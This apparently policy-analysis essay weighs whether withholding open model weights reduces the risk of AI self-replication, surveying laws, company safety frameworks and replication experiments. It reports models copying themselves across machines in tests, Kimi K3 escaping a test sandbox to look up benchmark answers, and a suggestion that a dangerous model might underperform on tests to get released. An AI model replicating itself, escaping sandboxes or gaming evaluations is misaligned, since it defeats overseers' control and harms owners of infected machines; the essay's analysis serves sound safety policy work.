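Congress has been considering several AI bills in 2026. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal from June that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Depending on the final wording, either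 could override SB 53.

According to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), the bill that House members unveiled in July would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. The power would apply after release, when an order could stop a closed model but not the downloaded copies of an open one. A power to block models would matter most for open weights if officials could use it before publication.

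Other lawmakers want Americans to use more open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of their Chinese competitors. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, made that appeal on 2 December, partly because open-weight models lower the cost of AI.

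### The European Union: replication named in law

*Recital 110* of the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, lists risks from models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'" among those that need attention. It also says that a model's risks depend on how its developer releases it and whether people can remove its guardrails. Recitals explain a law's purpose and guide officials and courts in applying it, but they don't create legal duties.

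Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce those risks, evaluate their models, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). They must start testing before a model first goes on the market, and the tests must include deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*.

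Developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open licence can skip some of the technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. This exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, whose developers have the same duties whether or not they publish the weights.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training takes more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the total includes fine-tuning and the computing used to generate training data, and the Commission should adjust the threshold as technology changes. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

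A common rule of thumb gives a rough idea of which open models these thresholds catch:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Alibaba trained its earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If it used the same amount for Qwen3.6-27B, the training took about 5.8 × 10^24 calculations, or 58% of the European threshold and 6% of California's. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so its training would pass the European threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, roughly the number Moonshot used for the much earlier Kimi K2. It would pass California's after about 160 trillion.

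On these estimates, the European presumption probably covers the largest open models but not the small one that copied itself across three borders in Palisade's demonstration. The Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users. But someone would first have to show the model was dangerous, most likely after its release.

These rules constrain people who modify an open model even less. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Criminal law would still apply to anyone who used the modified model to break into computers.

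### The Code of Practice and enforcement

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It requires signatories to examine four systemic risks for every model above the threshold: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It lists self-replication as a possible source of loss of control. The code comes closer to requiring a replication test than any other text that governments have issued or endorsed, but developers choose which tests to run.

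The Code's security rules treat open weights differently. Signatories must guard a model's weights against theft, including theft by the model itself, until they publish or delete the weights. A closed model is exempt if a more capable open one is already available. The exemption makes sense as a rule about theft, since there is little point in guarding a model weaker than one anyone can download. But each stronger open release also lowers the protection other developers have to provide.

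Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign the Code. Meta refused, and the first list of signatories in August 2025 included none of the big Chinese developers. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act when it offers a model in the EU, but it has to find another way to show that it complies.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model, though that would not affect copies people already have. No enforcement case about replication is publicly known.

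The European Commission has been slower to address agents, the form in which a model would replicate. In published answers about the Act, it described its thinking on agents as preliminary and said it was looking for contractors to help evaluate their safety and security.

### China and the 2024 red line

Most of the best open models come from China, so Chinese rules could affect this risk more than American or European ones. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines for AI. Under one of them, an AI must not replicate or upgrade itself unless people have given their approval and are helping it to do so. The rule applies to exact copies and also to new systems that are at least as capable. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao.

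The statement was not binding, and it left the meaning of "approval" unclear. In the replication experiments, people told the first agent to copy itself, so one could argue that they approved all the copies that followed. With open weights, anyone can give that approval. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) points out the same uncertainty in the red line on self-improvement.

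The paper by Clymer and colleagues came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its co-authors include Xudong Pan and Min Yang, two of the researchers behind the Fudan replication studies. It recommends that developers be able to stop AI systems from copying their own weights outside the developer's control before those systems can rapidly improve themselves to a catastrophic level. Without that safeguard, a system might escape and then become extremely dangerous after months or years of improving itself. Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as communication tools, and the thresholds do not bind any company. The recommendation also assumes that the weights are secret.

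China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warns that future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and try to seize control from humans. A second version in September 2025 added preventing loss of control to its principles and discussed how flaws in an open model can spread to products built on it. Both versions are guidance, and neither requires developers to test whether a model can replicate itself before publishing its weights.

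China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply mainly to companies that offer services to the public in mainland China. They don't cover someone abroad who downloads a Chinese model and runs it privately. Amendments to the country's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, add the law's first mention of AI and call for better monitoring of AI risks, but they don't limit open weights either.

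Presidents Trump and Xi planned to discuss AI safety, among other subjects, at their Washington summit in September 2026. As the summit opened, Hedlin (2026) complained in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that American policy on open weights had received surprisingly little attention.

### International statements

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a joint statement recognising that AI systems able to evade human oversight could pose severe risks. It gave autonomous replication without human permission as one example. The United States signed the statement, but China did not. The ministers agreed to work on thresholds for such risks but did not set any.

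In September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, signed by more than 200 public figures, urged governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. It suggested a ban on systems that can replicate themselves without human authorisation. Read literally, that ban would already prohibit several of the open models in the Fudan and Palisade tests.

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, advises governments without recommending particular policies. Its January 2025 edition lists autonomous replication among the abilities that could help an AI system escape control. The February 2026 edition concludes that current systems lack the abilities needed for a loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also warns that developers can't recall open weights. That edition came out three months before Palisade's study,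 so it doesn't cover the study's results.

Britain has no law on AI replication, but its AI Security Institute has done more than most government bodies to measure it. Black, Stickland and colleagues built *RepliBench* there. The institute cannot stop a release, so its results matter only if a developer or another part of government acts on them.

### How AI companies moved replication out of their thresholds

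Leading AI companies publish frameworks in which they promise to protect a model's weights better, limit its use or withhold it if its dangerous abilities cross a threshold. Three of these frameworks originally listed autonomous replication among those abilities.

| Company | Original rule | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: scoring 50% on a set of autonomy tasks would require the company's third level of safeguards, ASL-3 | 2024: a "checkpoint" that does not itself require ASL-3. 2026: no longer among the ASL-3 thresholds |
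| OpenAI | 2023: part of "model autonomy", a category that could delay deployment | 2025: a research category that does not affect releases |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: a critical level for models that could rent hardware and run copies of themselves on it | 2025: no longer a separate critical level |

Air and colleagues trace the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic explained its first change in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set a checkpoint at the ability to do a range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic saw this as an early sign of several abilities, including replication and automated AI research, and set a formal threshold for research. If a model reached the checkpoint, the company would test it further and speed up its own preparations, but would not automatically raise its safeguards.

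The reasons for the second change, in version 3.0, are less clear. The threshold may have become largely redundant, because it required ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic had already applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 over concerns about chemical and biological weapons.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists autonomous replication as a research category, meaning that the company studies it but doesn't make any release depend on it. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either too sudden or too lasting to remedy. Abilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet all of these criteria become research categories. Another example is deliberately underperforming on tests.

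There is a reasonable case for this. Replication is harmful mainly because of what the copies do, and the companies still have thresholds for AI research, cyberattacks or both. A model that is bad at hacking will not spread far on other people's machines. But an agent could also spread by renting servers, which takes no hacking, and a threshold for severe cyberattacks may require much more skill than taking over neglected devices does.

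The companies relaxed their rules while models were rapidly improving at replication. Claude Opus 4.6, which did best in Palisade's tests, came out in the same year that Anthropic removed replication from its thresholds. Palisade's tasks differed from Anthropic's 2023 tests, so the results don't show that the model would have crossed the old threshold. They do suggest that replication stopped being a formal trigger just as models became able to do it.

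### What publishers of open weights test before release

These frameworks matter less for replication by open models, because Anthropic publishes no weights and the other two companies keep their strongest models closed. The companies that release the leading open models have made fewer promises about replication, and none of them is known to test for it as a condition of release.

- **Meta.** Its *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, set limits for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. It did not include replication or loss of control.
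- **Z.AI.** The company signed the safety commitments that AI developers made at the Seoul summit, under its earlier name, Zhipu. But the framework for open weights that it wrote with Concordia AI leaves out loss of control, so it gives the company no reason to test for replication.
- **Alibaba and Moonshot AI.** Neither was among the companies that signed at Seoul, and neither has a published threshold for replication. Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data might make the model worse at breaking into machines, but doesn't address copying.
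- **Mistral.** As a signatory of the EU's Code, it has agreed to consider self-replication as a source of risk for any model above the threshold. This is the clearest commitment by a company known mainly for open weights.

OpenAI used a more demanding test before it released its open-weight models in August 2025. It fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as a capable attacker might, and found that it still did not reach OpenAI's "high" risk level. This is a sensible way to test an open model because it measures what others could turn the model into, rather than whether it refuses harmful requests. OpenAI also checked whether the model could help improve AI systems, but its published safety categories did not include replication.

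Outsiders have done most of the replication testing, after the models were released. The Fudan team, Palisade and Anthropic all tested open models that developers had already published. Their results can serve as a warning to the owners of vulnerable machines, but they come too late to affect the decision to publish the weights.

### How people used the evidence in 2026

Palisade presented its May study as a turning point. Min reports that Palisade's researchers told Euronews self-replication was "no longer hypothetical" and could make cyberattacks much harder to stop. Security specialists replied in several outlets that the targets were too easy and that human attackers were the more immediate concern. Neither group focused on whether developers should publish weights, and the study did not lead directly to a bill in Congress.

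The July attack on Hugging Face had a much faster political effect. House members unveiled the kill switch bill less than two weeks after the attack subsided. An expert quoted in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* said that events inside AI companies now affect everyone outside them. The agents in the attack ran on closed models that OpenAI could switch off, so the incident was a better argument for supervising AI companies than for restricting open weights.

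Anthropic brought open weights into the argument in late September, when it published its study of GLM-5.3 and argued that the model posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the dispute set Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours caution, against Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, who wants the United States to develop more open models. Both have money at stake, because Anthropic sells access to closed models and NVIDIA sells the chips people need to run open ones.

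In the same article, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, says the clearest reason to support open models is to prevent a few companies from gaining too much power. Hedlin accepts that open models create special safety problems, but concludes that the United States should make safer open models a national priority so that China does not control the field. Scientific American's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* describes their popularity as a sign that developer-controlled safeguards have limits.

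Two weeks after the GLM-5.3 study, Anthropic published Zhou and Freeman's warning about replication on household devices, and Reuters and other news organisations reported it within a day. The researchers called for people to make their systems harder to infect and to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). They did not ask governments to ban open models.

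Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) described the threat as "less novel than it seems". Mirai did spread across similar devices in 2016, and the measures Anthropic recommended would also help against ordinary malware.

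## Would holding back new weights reduce the risk?

Holding back new weights would probably reduce the risk a little, by delaying replicators that are more capable than the ones people can already build. It would not affect the small open models that have already copied themselves in tests. The delay would be short unless nearly every leading developer took part, and it would mainly help people who used the time to secure their machines.

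### The case for restraint

The most common argument for holding back weights is that publishing them can't be undone. This is a good reason to wait if the developer expects to learn something in the meantime, such as the result of a safety test, but a weak reason to withhold a model that is no more dangerous than those already available.

A stronger release could also improve existing replicators, because they could download the new model and switch to it. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he expects open weights to become "probably bad" once models can replicate and adapt autonomously, or make AI research significantly faster. He is otherwise unusually tolerant of open weights. He estimates that open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average,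 but thinks their benefits would probably outweigh this because they help outside researchers work on preventing an AI takeover.

It is debatable whether open models have reached that point. They have copied themselves between prepared machines, but they have not earned enough money to keep themselves running or survived attempts by the machines' owners to remove them.

The third argument is about consent. The publisher of a model gains users and influence, while a replicator would harm people whose machines it took over, and they never agreed to that risk. Greenblatt calls releasing a model with dangerous biological abilities a "unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate body makes the decision. The same objection applies to closed developers, since Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiments.

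### The case for release

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that it is too late to keep advanced hacking ability away from attackers because capable weights are already public. This is true of the abilities existing models have, but open models are still improving quickly, so new releases could still add to what attackers can do.

Holding back new weights in one country would also leave other countries' models available. The US government restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 and lifted the order after about eighteen days. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, argues that the capability still existed despite the order, which only stopped the United States from watching how people used it.

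According to Raschka's December figures, the lag between open and closed models would have been the same if American developers had published no weights, because the best open model was Chinese. If Chinese developers had published none, the lag would have been at most 84 days longer.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* argues that a ban on models that fail safety tests could still work. Most users get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on American companies' servers, and US law can reach both. The article acknowledges that reaching companies abroad would take international cooperation, particularly with China. Such a ban would deter ordinary businesses more than a self-replicating AI, which needs only one copy of the weights from anywhere. But the ban would make the largest models harder to run, because few people own enough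 hardware and cloud companies could refuse to host them.

Open models also let outsiders study the danger. The Fudan, Palisade and Toronto teams all used them, and other researchers can repeat the tests without a developer's permission. According to *Media Monitor*, some experts compare open models to open-source software and argue that they have similar safety advantages. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, presents the attack on Hugging Face as a clear example of open models making defence easier. Some also argue that if many people had capable AI of their own, they could defend themselves against rogue AI.

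However, most of this research may not need the largest models. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay found little sign that safety researchers had used the full-size DeepSeek models, and said they mostly used small ones with 8 or 32 billion parameters. If that is still true, withholding only the largest models would do little harm to this research. But small models are also the easiest for a replicator to move, which makes them among the most useful to it. Greenblatt notes that the case for open weights would be much weaker if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

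In April, Lambert argued in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (2026) that broad restrictions could leave the world less prepared for cyberattacks. After a wave of serious software flaws became public in October, he wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that the cyber risks of AI models had started to materialise. However, he took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

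The last argument is that closed models concentrate power. The NTIA lists spreading control beyond a few large developers among the benefits of open weights. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricting access could strengthen a few companies and US agencies while drawing money away from fixing insecure systems. This argument holds even if replication is a serious danger, so people have to weigh the two risks against each other. Open weights spread power only partly, because a handful of companies still make the chips.

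Lawfare cites an anonymous source who told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies lobby the Trump administration to ban open-weight models. This lobbying is a reason to check their evidence carefully, but it doesn't make their arguments wrong.

### The marginal-risk test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* proposes a six-step test for judging how much risk open models add. Kapoor, Bommasani and their colleagues designed the test to assess deliberate misuse, and left AI takeover out of their analysis because they considered it speculative. The table applies the test to a hypothetical new open model that someone might use to build a replicator.

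| Step | Question for the new model |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who would release the replicator, with what resources, and onto which machines? |
| Existing risk | What can ordinary worms, and replicators using older open models, already do? |
| Existing defences | How well do patching, monitoring and takedowns work on those machines? |
| Added risk | Does the new model replicate more often, on cheaper hardware or against better defences? |
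| Ease of new defences | Could owners fix the weaknesses it would exploit, and how soon? |
| Uncertainty | How far do results against easy targets apply to real networks? |

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Their own analysis found that open models added little risk in finding software flaws but a lot in making sexual images of people without their consent. They reported these findings in early 2024 and said the answers would change as models and defences did.

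How much holding back new weights would reduce the risk of replication depends on which models are already public. An autonomous replicator can't use a closed model without stealing its weights or relying on a company that can cut it off, so the first open model able to copy itself added a lot of risk. But Qwen3.6-27B is now public, and it produced working replicas in a third of its first-round runs at Palisade. Holding back another model of the same size that succeeded in 35% of runs would therefore hardly reduce the risk.

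Several releases that each add a little risk can still be dangerous together. As an invented example, suppose replicators have a reproduction number (R) of 0.7, so that outbreaks die out, and each new open model raises R by 10%. After four releases R would be 1.02, and outbreaks could grow. The fourth release would take R above 1, but only because the first three had already raised it. Each developer could truthfully say that its model was only slightly more dangerous than the last one.

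A better rule would compare the total risk with a limit set in advance. The limit should depend on current defences, because the same model is less dangerous once people have secured their machines. For replication, the limit could be a maximum success rate against a standard set of realistic targets, which testers would update as defences improved.

Moonshot AI does not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and says that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Under this rule, the permitted level rises as closed companies release better models. The closed frontier is also the wrong baseline for replication, because a replicating AI can't freely run those closed models.

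Even a good marginal-risk test would not settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that such a test doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits and covers only dangers people have already thought of.

### Which measure helps in which scenario

The value of any measure depends on how a rogue system would start.

| Measure | A closed model escapes with its weights | Someone builds a replicator on an open model |
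|---|---|---|
| Guarding closed weights | Could prevent it | Almost no effect |
| Limiting new open releases | Little effect | Delays stronger versions, but not those using existing models |
| Securing and monitoring machines | Slows the spread, though a stronger model may find other ways in | Slows the spread and may stop it |

If the main danger is an escaped closed model, guarding its weights matters a great deal, because they would give a rogue system abilities months ahead of any public model. Limits on open releases would barely reduce that danger. But if open models are good enough to run a self-replicating system, guarding closed weights does little to stop one, and limits on open releases become more useful.

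The two scenarios can also combine. Restricting releases would weaken any open model that a closed one installed as its substitute, and guarding closed weights would limit how strong a network of open models could become. Securing ordinary machines helps in every case, so it is a sensible priority for anyone unsure which scenario is more likely.

### What a six-month delay would buy

Suppose a closed model gains a new hacking ability in January and open models, trailing by three months, gain it in April. If every developer of leading open models waited another six months to release new weights, open models would have the ability in October, and defenders would have nine months to prepare instead of three.

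How much that helps depends on how quickly people fix their machines. All the figures in the table are invented. The table assumes that a replicator using the new ability would have an R of 1.5 if nobody fixed any flaws, and that R falls in proportion to the share of flaws that owners have fixed.

| | Open release after 3 months | Open release after 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws left if owners fix 10% of the remainder each month | 73% | 39% |
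| R on those machines | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| Flaws left if owners fix 2% of the remainder each month | 94% | 83% |
| R on those machines | 1.41 | 1.25 |

Holding back new weights could make an otherwise growing outbreak die out among well-run companies. It would mostly postpone an outbreak among neglected household devices, because owners who never install updates gain nothing from the delay unless the manufacturer or internet provider acts.

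Something like this happened in 2026, when Anthropic at first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months after announcing the model, Anthropic judged that other models with similar abilities had arrived, including the open GLM-5.3. But much of those five months would have gone on writing fixes for the vulnerabilities and persuading people to install them.

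If developers delayed every release by six months, defenders with closed models would also keep a longer lead. At the pace in Mozilla's trend for closed models, a three-month lead would let them handle tasks about one and a half times as long as open models could. A nine-month lead would raise that to about three times. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that security researchers already expect companies using closed models to have an edge over attackers using open ones.

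The delay would have drawbacks. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Those defenders would have to wait or pay for a closed model. Companies that sell closed models would have another six months without a cheap competitor.

A delay by a single developer would reduce the risk much less. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by Moonshot's measure, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash model was already better at hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot had held its model back for six months, attackers could have used DeepSeek's instead.

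### Testing and staged release

A developer can offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights later. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, which it launched on 16 July 2026 with the weights due by 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI (2026) jointly tested the model's hacking ability. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, they found it well behind the leading American models but ahead of the open GLM-5.2. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Moonshot later published the weights.

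The assessment focused on hacking, but a replication test could fit into an 11-day gap. Fifty two-hour runs, done one after another, would take just over four days. With 24 H100s for the original and 24 for the copy, the runs would cost about $29,000 at Amazon's prices. Testers should also fine-tune the model to replicate, much as OpenAI fine-tuned its model for hacking before releasing it in 2025.

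Eleven days may not be long enough to discover unexpected behaviour. Constantin reports that in August K3 attracted scrutiny for escaping a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. By then its weights were public. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay raised another difficulty, that a dangerous model might deliberately do badly in tests so that its developer would release it and it could replicate.

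Longer release stages would allow more time. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a newsletter article about closed models, suggests giving a new model first to selected defenders, then to all security teams as important software becomes safer, and finally to the public. An open developer could add a last stage in which it publishes the weights. Testing is most useful before that stage, while the developer can still tighten the rules or withdraw the model.

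Someone also has to decide which test results would stop a release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes sorting models into tiers by ability and judging, for each tier, whether publishing the weights is safe under current conditions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that developers and governments have no common standard for this. Without one, a developer can test a model thoroughly, get a worrying result and publish the weights anyway.

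### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Refusals are easy to remove from an open model because the withheld knowledge is still in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the knowledge out. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material related to biological weapons removed. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. One version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text, and another used a small model to check some of them first.

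The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject and about as well as the others on general tests. They also resisted fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could still use the information. Adding a second safeguard helped, but none of the defences they tried withstood the combination of fine-tuning and supplied text.

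Moonshot used filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. During development, it noticed that hacking ability was rising along with general ability. It removed security-related data from two of the later stages of training and kept ordinary programming tasks. On its test of exploiting recently disclosed software flaws, a version without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts. The released model solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%.

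The filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. One likely reason is that general programming practice teaches much of what a hacker needs. Another is that Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so it probably kept what K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered the text before training began. Moonshot's comparison doesn't show whether fine-tuning could restore the lost skill.

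Filtering would probably do even less against replication. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works best for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and less well for general tendencies such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. A replicator needs to copy files, install software, free up disk space and start a server, and many ordinary manuals and programming forums explain how. An agent that didn't know a step could look it up. Someone who wanted to restore the skills by fine-tuning could use public instructions or records of successful attempts. Suitable training text for biological weapons may be much harder to get. The set O'Brien and colleagues used, together with related sets and their tests, cost over $200,000 to make.

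Filtering could still make break-ins less likely to succeed. If it cut Qwen3.6-27B's break-ins in Palisade's first round by about a tenth, about as much as it lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score, the model's replication rate would fall from 33% to 30%. That would stop an outbreak only if R was barely above 1, and it would not affect an agent that rented its machines. To make replication itself much harder, a developer would have to remove so much knowledge about running computers that few people would want the model for programming.
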